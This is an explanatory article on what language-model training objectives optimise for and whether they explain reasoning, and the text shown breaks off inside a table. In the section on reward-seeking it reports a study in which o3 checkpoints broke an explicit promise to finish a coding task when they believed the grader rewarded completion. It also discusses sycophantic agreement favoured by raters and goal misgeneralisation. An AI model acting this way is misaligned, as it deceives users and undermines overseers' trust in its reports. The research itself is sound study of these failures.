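# What next-token training and human preference rankings optimise for, and whether they explain a language model's reasoning

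## How is a chat model trained, and what could "optimise for" mean?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It starts as a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, which its developers then train further in several rounds. People often say that a chat model "just predicts the next word" or "just produces what people like to hear". Both phrases describe a real part of the training, but researchers disagree about whether either one explains how a model gets from a question to a correct answer. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "optimise for" and "reason".

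### The machinery

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer comes out one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers inside the calculation. Modern models have billions to trillions of them, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 1*, from a course on training chat models.

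Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the right ones, and then adjust the parameters to make it small, which is all that "optimizing a model" means in IBM's *What is a loss function?*. The usual method is gradient descent. The training software works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with fresh data. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step:

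$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, something scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward.

### The stages of training

Suppose a user writes, "I think 91 is prime, right?" 91 is not prime, because it is 7 times 13. Each stage of training affects the model's reply differently.

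Next-token training comes first and uses by far the most text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and documents, according to Lambert. It minimises the log loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The loss does not directly depend on whether the text is true. If the next line of a forum thread was "yep, prime", the model gets a lower loss for giving those words a higher probability, even if the number isn't prime.

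This stage produces a base model, which continues text without necessarily answering anything. In Lambert's example, the base model Llama 3.1 405B received the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built from it by further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. Base models no longer simply reflect web text. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model whose makers published every stage and all the data. It describes a "midtraining" mix of high-quality text, added before any chat training, that is meant to start developing the model's reasoning.

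The next stage is fine-tuning on example answers. People, or now often other models, write good replies to sample prompts, and the model trains on those replies. The loss is still the log loss on the next token, but the training text is different. An example answer to the question about 91 might read "No, 91 = 7 × 13", and training makes replies like it more probable.

Training on preference rankings comes next. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players in 2017, and Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned it into the standard method for training a general assistant, with a model called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from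 following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well, with a KL penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

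In a ranking, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If two replies both wrongly called 91 prime, the rater would still pick one.

Despite the "human" in the name, much of the feedback now comes from AI raters. Lambert adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI rankings in their latest models. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that rankings from an AI judge may carry over the judge's biases. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, used an existing open reward model and collected no new human labels for this stage.

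Since about 2024, developers have added reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check might compare a final answer with a known one or run a program against its tests. If the question were whether 91 is prime, the check would pass "not prime" and fail "prime", regardless of which answer the user preferred. Lambert's rough sizes for three training recipes show how this stage has grown.

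| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | about 10,000 | about 1 million | over 100,000 worked solutions to start; about 800,000 samples later |
| Preference rankings | 33,000 prompts | about 1 million pairs | reward models join in at the last stage |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, scored by the reward model | about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers | large-scale, on checkable problems, until scores level off |

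The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek's developers trained on checkable problems first and went back to example answers afterwards. The *Rufus-Air* team put the preference stage last to give the model less time to learn to exploit the learned reward. In several recipes from 2026, developers train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3, and then use all of them to teach a single final model. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish full details, so any account of what those models trained on is partly a guess based on open models.

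### Three meanings of "optimise for"

The plainest meaning of "optimise for" is the **training objective**, the quantity that the training procedure increases or decreases. For an open model, this is documented. The early stages minimise log loss, the next maximises the reward-model score minus the KL penalty, and the one after that maximises the share of checks passed.

"Optimise for" can also refer to the **best-scoring behaviour**, which is what a model would do if it scored as well as possible on that quantity. This behaviour is not always obvious or welcome. If raters tend to rank replies higher when they agree with the user, the best-scoring reply to the question about 91 may be a friendly yes, even though nobody wrote "agree with the user" into the procedure. A real model may fall well short of the optimum, because training ends, data run out and gradient descent only takes small steps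 from the current model.

The remaining meaning is the **model's own goal**, if it has one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, separate what a system is optimised *to do* from what it optimises *for*. A bottle cap, in their example, is optimised to hold water in, because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that does, but the cap itself has no goal. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and picks those that score high on an objective it represents. Good results on the training objective do not establish that a system does this, because it depends on how the system works internally.

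Even when a system does pursue a goal, that goal can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, so training doesn't favour one goal over the other, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar experiment with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end. The failure was partial. The agents still picked up the coin more often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, and they missed it less often when some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

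### Does training on reward produce a model that wants reward?

The best-known argument against assuming that a system's training objective is its goal comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner expects that reinforcement learning generally won't produce such agents, because reward enters the update after the agent has acted and strengthens whatever computations led to the action. For example, a trainer might press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led the robot to do this concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. It strengthens computations about the button only if they were already present and steering the robot.

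Turner thinks training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek it. The opposite reasoning would also predict that humans seek genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it, but most humans do not care how common their genes become. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that reliably goes with reward, such as reaching the goal, or reaching red objects if the goal is the only red one.

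So the training objective does not determine the model's goal. That part of the argument seems right from the mechanism alone, and the CoinRun agents support it. The prediction that reward-seeking will not arise is a separate claim and less well supported. Turner limited it to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes the one Ouyang and colleagues used, and the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records that the writer Gwern disputes it for a broad range of others. Turner also noted in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model might affect the prediction. It does, because a language model has read about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so unlike a robot that has never encountered the idea of reward, it can have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. For this reason, Turner withdrew one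 of the original arguments in a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and rated reward optimisation more likely than before, but still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite contents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit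 promise.

The models were checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the model became more sensitive to the supposed grader during training.

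This is good evidence that a language model can learn to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. On this one task, the result even comes near Turner's own criterion, since the late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The result does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to another goal. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, and the upward trend was stronger on some of their coding tests than on others.

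A mistaken "yes" to the user's question about 91 could therefore have several causes, all of which produce the same reply. Training may have strengthened a simple habit of agreeing, or the model may be working out what will please this user or what a grader would rate highly.

### Pattern matching and inference

"Reasoning" also needs defining. Pattern matching means producing an answer from its resemblance to training examples, so that success depends on familiar content or wording. Inference means reaching a conclusion through intermediate results that bear on it, in a way that carries over to new content. A person can factor 91 into 7 times 13 by remembering it from school, which is pattern matching, or by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and then 7, which is inference. Both methods give the right answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which one was used.

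Three checks pull the two apart:

- **Does success survive changed content?** Plenty of text mentions that 91 only looks prime. Far less mentions 8,633, which is 89 times 97.
- **Do the intermediate results affect the answer?** If a model writes "7 × 13 = 91" before its verdict, an experimenter can alter that line and see whether the verdict changes.
- **Does the ability extend to longer problems?** Trying primes in order finds a factor of 91 on the fourth division and of 8,633 on the twenty-fourth. A reasoner that gets each division right 99% of the time would get through the first search without a slip about 96% of the time and the second about 79%. Accuracy that sinks gently with length suggests error-prone steps, and accuracy that collapses outside familiar cases suggests memory.

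Real models have shown signs of both memorisation and reasoning on the same task. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 and two other models of that period to decode words in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, writing out their steps. Accuracy generally fell as the number of places grew, as expected of a reasoner that makes occasional mistakes. But it jumped at 13 places, which requires the most steps but is also the most common shift on the internet. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded word was. The researchers conclude that the models combined memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic version of genuine reasoning.

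The border between pattern matching and other mechanisms is blurred even when researchers define it exactly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching as substitution. If two fragments of input have always led to the same result in the same context, a learner may swap one for the other. Its "coverage" is the set of inputs it can reach from its training examples by chains of such swaps, and anything beyond that needs some other mechanism. They trained small networks on made-up two-step problems, in which the first two symbols determine a hidden value, and that value and a third symbol determine the answer. Accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the networks trained. On inputs within coverage, the networks did better the more often the training data had shown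 two fragments to be interchangeable.

Yet when the team looked inside a network that had succeeded, they found it had grouped the fragments by their hidden value, the intermediate result a step-by-step solver would compute. Such a network might well count as inferring by the check on intermediate results, but it plainly fails the check on new content.

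## What does training on the next token optimise for?

The log loss at a single position in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, as Dalvi explains in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (2025). If the text is "91 is composite" (not prime) and the model gave "composite" a probability of 0.7, the loss at that token is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). The probabilities of the other tokens affect this loss only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

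### The best possible model

Suppose that after some context, writers continue with token $x$ a fraction $p(x)$ of the time, and the model gives that token a probability of $q(x)$. The expected loss is the average of $-\log q(x)$ over what writers actually do, and it splits into two parts:

$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

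The entropy measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the mismatch between the writers' probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the best possible model reproduces each token's conditional probability in the text. It also reproduces the probabilities of whole documents, since the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before.

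This derivation does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose writers follow "91 is" with "composite" 70% of the time and "prime" 30% of the time.

| Model's probability for "composite" | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% scores worse than one that gives each answer 50%. It does slightly better whenever the writer was right, but each mistaken "prime" adds 3 nats to its loss. The objective therefore rewards reproducing the writers' errors as often as the writers make them. Base models do repeat mistakes from their training text, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as "garbage in, garbage out". Always choosing the most probable token would give "composite"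 every time here, but only because most of the writers are right.

The example assumes the model sees only "91 is", but real contexts are longer, and the best prediction depends on the whole context. Suppose half the occurrences come from textbooks, where 98% of writers put "composite", and half from forum posts, where 42% do. The overall share is still 70%. A model that ignores the source can't get its average loss below 0.61 nats, while one that recognises the source and matches each group's frequencies averages 0.39. Training therefore favours working out what kind of writer produced the text. As a result, the same model can give the true answer 98% of the time after a prompt that reads like a textbook, and "prime" more often than not after one that reads like a forum post.

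Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, relied on this effect in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked whether next-token prediction could ever surpass people, he answered that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would say. That may work, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it, because matching $p$ is the best policy only on contexts that the text contains. A prompt that describes a writer wiser than any in the training data has no $p$ to match, so the answer depends on how the network generalises.

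### Why log loss rewards calibrated probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Many ways of scoring forecasts don't encourage calibration. If a model's score were the probability it gave to the correct token, its expected score on "91 is" would be $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to the token that is correct 70% of the time. That score is highest when the model is certain ($q = 1$). Under log loss, the expected loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where its derivative, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero.

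A trained model never reaches the true optimum, but Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect calibration anyway. Suppose we multiply the probability of every output above some threshold probability by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they total 1 again. If the model is overconfident about the group above the threshold as a whole, an $s$ slightly below 1 lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident, an $s$ slightly above 1 does. Gradient descent should find such a simple correction, so a model at a local minimum of the loss is neither overconfident nor underconfident about that group. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though reinforcement learning later made it less well calibrated.

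Calibration is a modest achievement, because a model that knows nothing can pass the same test by spreading its probability evenly over all possible outputs. The 70% in the example is calibrated to what people write after "91 is", so it shouldn't be read as a degree of belief about the number 91, where there is no need for uncertainty.

### Prediction and compression

Apart from the choice of units, log loss is also the length of the shortest code that a model's predictions allow for a text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this idea to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951, which founded information theory.

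Arithmetic coding uses a model's next-token probabilities to encode a text in binary digits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so that "composite" gets the interval from 0 to 0.7 and "prime" gets the rest. It keeps the interval of the token that occurred, divides that in the same way for the following token, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the final interval equals the probability that the model gave to the whole text. Any number inside it identifies the text to a receiver who has the same model, and writing down such a number takes about $-\log_2(\text{width})$ binary digits, so more probable texts need fewer digits. In the example, the matching model uses 0.88 bits per completion on average and the overconfident one uses 1.35.

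Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran this procedure with real models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, against 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it reduced patches of photographs to 43.4%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Small networks that the team trained only on Wikipedia compressed neither, and roughly doubled the size of the images.

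These rates leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. When Delétang and colleagues included its parameters at two bytes each, Llama 2's compressed version of the gigabyte of Wikipedia came to about fourteen gigabytes. Including them matters because a model could reach a very low loss on its training text by storing the text in its parameters. Counting the parameters or measuring loss on new text would reveal this.

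The equivalence between prediction and compression isn't enough to support Sutskever's claim that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023, a transcribed conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang). The equivalence runs in both directions, so gzip is also a next-symbol predictor, and Delétang and colleagues used it to generate text. Spelling, clichés and page layouts all compress, and a bit saved on one of them counts as much as a bit saved by following an argument. To conclude that good compression takes reasoning, one has to show that some of the remaining bits can be saved only by reasoning.

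### When good prediction takes computation

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can require more intelligence than producing it. One of the essay's examples is a list of products, each followed by its prime factors. A writer can easily produce the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing the two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest, unless it has seen the line before. A harder example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The writer computed each hash from its text, but the model would have to work out the text from the hash.

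Even ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that the scientists themselves may not have been able to foresee. A writer may spend days revising an essay, but the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person well.

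Sutskever's version, from the conversation with Huang, uses a detective novel. On the last page, the detective announces that the culprit's name is... and the model must predict the next word. If the model has followed the clues, it can give the right name a high probability; otherwise it must divide the probability among the suspects.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that practically every task has room above human performance, including computing digits of π, so the comparison reveals little about prediction in particular. Another noted that the title is about the trained models, while the argument concerns only what the task demands. Both objections seem correct, but they don't refute the narrower claim that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.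 Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models already beat people at predicting the next token of web text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, caution that this advantage may come partly from the models' broader general knowledge, and that it doesn't show they can plan.

### From "would lower the loss" to "training finds it"

These examples show that inference would lower the loss, but not that training produces inference. The best possible model in the derivation has unlimited computing power, and no real network will come anywhere near its performance on the list of hashes. A real network can also lower its loss in easier ways than inference.

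The detective novel shows how weak the incentive to follow a plot can be. Take a book of 100,000 tokens with ten equally likely suspects. Naming the culprit with certainty instead of guessing reduces the loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, at one position. Averaged over the book, that is about 0.00002 nats per token, far less than a model could gain by learning the author's punctuation. A model can also get part of this reduction without following the plot, since in many such novels the culprit is someone the reader has had little reason to suspect. But a model trains on a great many texts, and tracking who knew what improves its predictions across them. Once it has learned the easy regularities, more of the remaining improvement has to come from predictions like this one.

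There is some direct evidence that training on prediction can produce internal variables it doesn't explicitly target. Sutskever described an early OpenAI network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. As its predictions improved, one of its units came to track whether the review was favourable. However, detecting sentiment is very different from deduction, and the wording of nearly every review makes its sentiment clear. A better test is a task where inference is easy to define and would clearly lower the loss, and where researchers can check whether the network learns it.

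### A task where training on correct prefixes teaches a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan built such a task. They start from an older complaint about models that write one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains an error about 87% of the time. They consider this a problem with *using* a model. The complaint assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well, in which case a program that checks the answer and backtracks could correct the errors. They ask whether training produces an accurate next-token predictor in the first place.

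In training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from its own output, an arrangement called teacher forcing. The path-finding task shows how this can go wrong. The model gets a list of arrows between numbered points, in random order, along with a start and a goal. The arrows form a star, with several separate arms leading out from the start. If the arms are 12→40→7→25 and 12→3→61→88, and the goal is 88, the correct answer is "12, 3, 61, 88".

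Only the first step out of the centre requires a decision, and the model could make it easily by working backwards from 88, tracing the arrow that ends there back to 61, then the arrow that ends at 61, and so on to the centre. But when the model is trained to predict 61, it has already been shown "12, 3", so it needs only to find the arrow that starts at 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's movements. The cheat predicts every token after the first step perfectly, so training on those tokens no longer teaches the backward search. The model can then learn the search only from the first step, where a search with even one wrong link ends at an arbitrary point and scores no better than a guess.

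The researchers trained models on 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than guessing, choosing the correct arm about one time in $d$ on graphs with $d$ arms. This happened with transformers (the usual design for language models), whether trained from scratch or pretrained, and with Mamba, a different kind of network. To confirm the explanation, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, and the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Even small models learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Hiding the correct prefix during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

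Here, searching would lower the loss and the network can represent the search, but training still doesn't find it. So we can't conclude that a model infers just because inference would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained on novels might have the same trouble with plots, because a writer must settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it.

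### How general is the failure?

In the main reply, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund calls the broader claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Frydenlund first confirmed the failure, even on graphs with only nine points and with unlimited new examples, but then found that small changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change listed each arm's arrows in order, though still mixed in with those of other arms. Another blanked out or scrambled some of the revealed answer during training. With "3" hidden, the model can't look up the next point and has to reach 61 by working back from 88. That is a shorter version of the search needed for the first step, so the model can build up the full search from easier parts. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because it offers no such easier parts. The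 changes worked less well as the graphs grew, and none of the graphs was large.

Whether the failure appears depends on details that seem minor. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary transformers learn the star task if the loss covers the whole sequence, including the description of the graph, which is closer to how developers train base models. They needed far more examples when the loss covered only the answer. But the amount of data needed still rose steeply with the size of the graph, and much faster than for diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order and filled in the path from the goal backwards. Changing the task so that both kinds of model had to learn the same steps removed the difference in data.

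*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure when the graph is described in the prompt, but reports that a model succeeds in finding paths through one fixed graph that it has memorised in its parameters.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed the objective so that at each position the model also predicts tokens further ahead. On stars with two arms, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. In a simplified two-layer network, they traced the improvement to a backward search, in which the first layer picks out the goal and the second finds the point that leads to it.

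They also tested trees that branch at every point, where knowing the previous step doesn't reveal the next one. Models trained on the next token did begin to learn these, and they improved with more data and larger size. Language is surely more like the tree than the star, since few sentences have only one possible continuation after the first word. But on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a set of conditions, accuracy was 10% with next-token training and 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On an arithmetic game, the gain from looking ahead was small, from 60% to 65%.

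*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on mazes and Sudoku from a related method, in which the network works several steps ahead internally before it commits to a token. Developers have taken up part of this idea. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was trained with multi-token prediction, so "next-token training" slightly simplifies how some leading models are trained.

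These replies show that next-token training can teach planning, contrary to the strong reading of Bachmann and Nagarajan's result. But when the answer's first token depends on intermediate steps that the text leaves out, the model may need an enormous number of examples to discover those steps, or may learn a shortcut instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the difficulty goes away if the text spells out the steps before the answer. A base model's ability to infer should therefore depend heavily on how often its training text includes the intermediate steps.

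### Facts that no inference can recover

Other questions can't be worked out. Nothing else in a text implies a person's birthday, so a model can know it only if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Their theory explains why a well-trained base model would err here even if every sentence in its training data were true. They compare writing a statement with judging one. Mix true statements with an equal share of random false ones, and use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let $\text{err}$ be the rate at which the model generates falsehoods and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ the rate at which the judge gets a statement wrong. Then

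$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at the judge's threshold. For birthdays the ratio is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. Log loss keeps $\delta$ small too. So if true and false statements look alike to the model, it will produce false ones.

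For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays do, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate how likely the next observation is to be new. After an unfamiliar name and the words "was born on", the text will almost certainly continue with a date. A calibrated model spreads its probability over the whole calendar, so whichever date it produces is nearly always wrong. The theorem subtracts a correction for limited data, which can be large. With a million training examples, the 20% drops below 8%, and with a hundred million it is about 18%.

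Answering "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but a base model can output that only as often as writers do in the same context. People who write "was born on" seldom go on to say they don't know the date.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some other errors, such as miscounting letters, to the model rather than the data. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. There is a procedure for finding the answer, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got it right by spelling the word out letter by letter. One obstacle is that the network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters.

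The theory grew out of an earlier framework (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) that defines a fact as a statement that the source of the documents could produce. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on that framework, points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Even a correct new deduction would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the theorist decide which statements are valid, but it still assumes that the training text contains only valid ones.

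The bound applies only to models that stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates but would be terrible at predicting text. Later training could in principle make a model more like that system, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining error on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly still scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

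## What do human preference rankings optimise for?

A base model repeats a misconception about as often as the people who wrote its training text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people rarely want this. A model should know about a mistake that half of people make, but it shouldn't make that mistake in half of its answers on the subject.

Preference rankings let developers select among the answers a model could write. People can often judge which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, another lecture from the same course. Raters for the early Claude models marked how much better one answer was on an eight-point scale, but nearly all developers reduce such judgements to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer before training. When raters rank several answers at once, developers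 often split the ranking into pairs.

### From choices to scores

Developers turn these choices into scores with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

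Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, raters prefer each one half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they prefer A 73% of the time, which is odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If it is higher by 2, they prefer A 88% of the time.

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, its loss is

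$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This is the log loss again, with the rater's choice in place of the next token. The reward model is therefore also a predictor, and the best one matches how often raters choose each answer. If 73% of them prefer A to B, the ideal gap between their rewards is about 1. The gap reflects how consistently raters choose A, which isn't the same as how much better A is. For example, the gap is larger when every rater notices that A is slightly better than when half of them miss that A is much better.

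Rankings of answers to the same prompt can't determine the absolute level of their rewards. Adding 5 to every answer's reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it affects neither the loss nor the predicted choices. Rewards for different prompts are therefore not comparable, and a poem with a reward of 2 isn't necessarily better than an answer about 91 with a reward of 1.

The loss also doesn't depend on whether the raters were right or how the language model arrived at its answer. If 62% of raters prefer a confident "Yes, 91 is prime" to a curt "No, it isn't", the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher. The reward depends only on the text, so "91 = 7 × 13" gets the same score whether the language model worked it out, remembered it or added it after deciding that 91 isn't prime.

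### The objective and its solution

If developers trained the language model to maximise the reward alone, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story-writing and code. In practice, the language model may also drift towards unusual answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

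The KL penalty guards against both problems by keeping the model near the reference model, the one from which this stage starts. For a single prompt, with $\pi(y)$ for the trained model's probability of answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets its price. To find the best $\pi$, we can write $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it into the logarithm:

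$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks like a set of probabilities, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be its total over all answers, and divide by it to define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

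The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when the KL divergence is zero, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. This model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for a whole sequence of states, and notes that it was already known from work that treats control as a form of statistical inference.

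Suppose the reference model has three possible replies to "I think 91 is prime, right?", with the probabilities and rewards below.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best model at β = 1 | Best model at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
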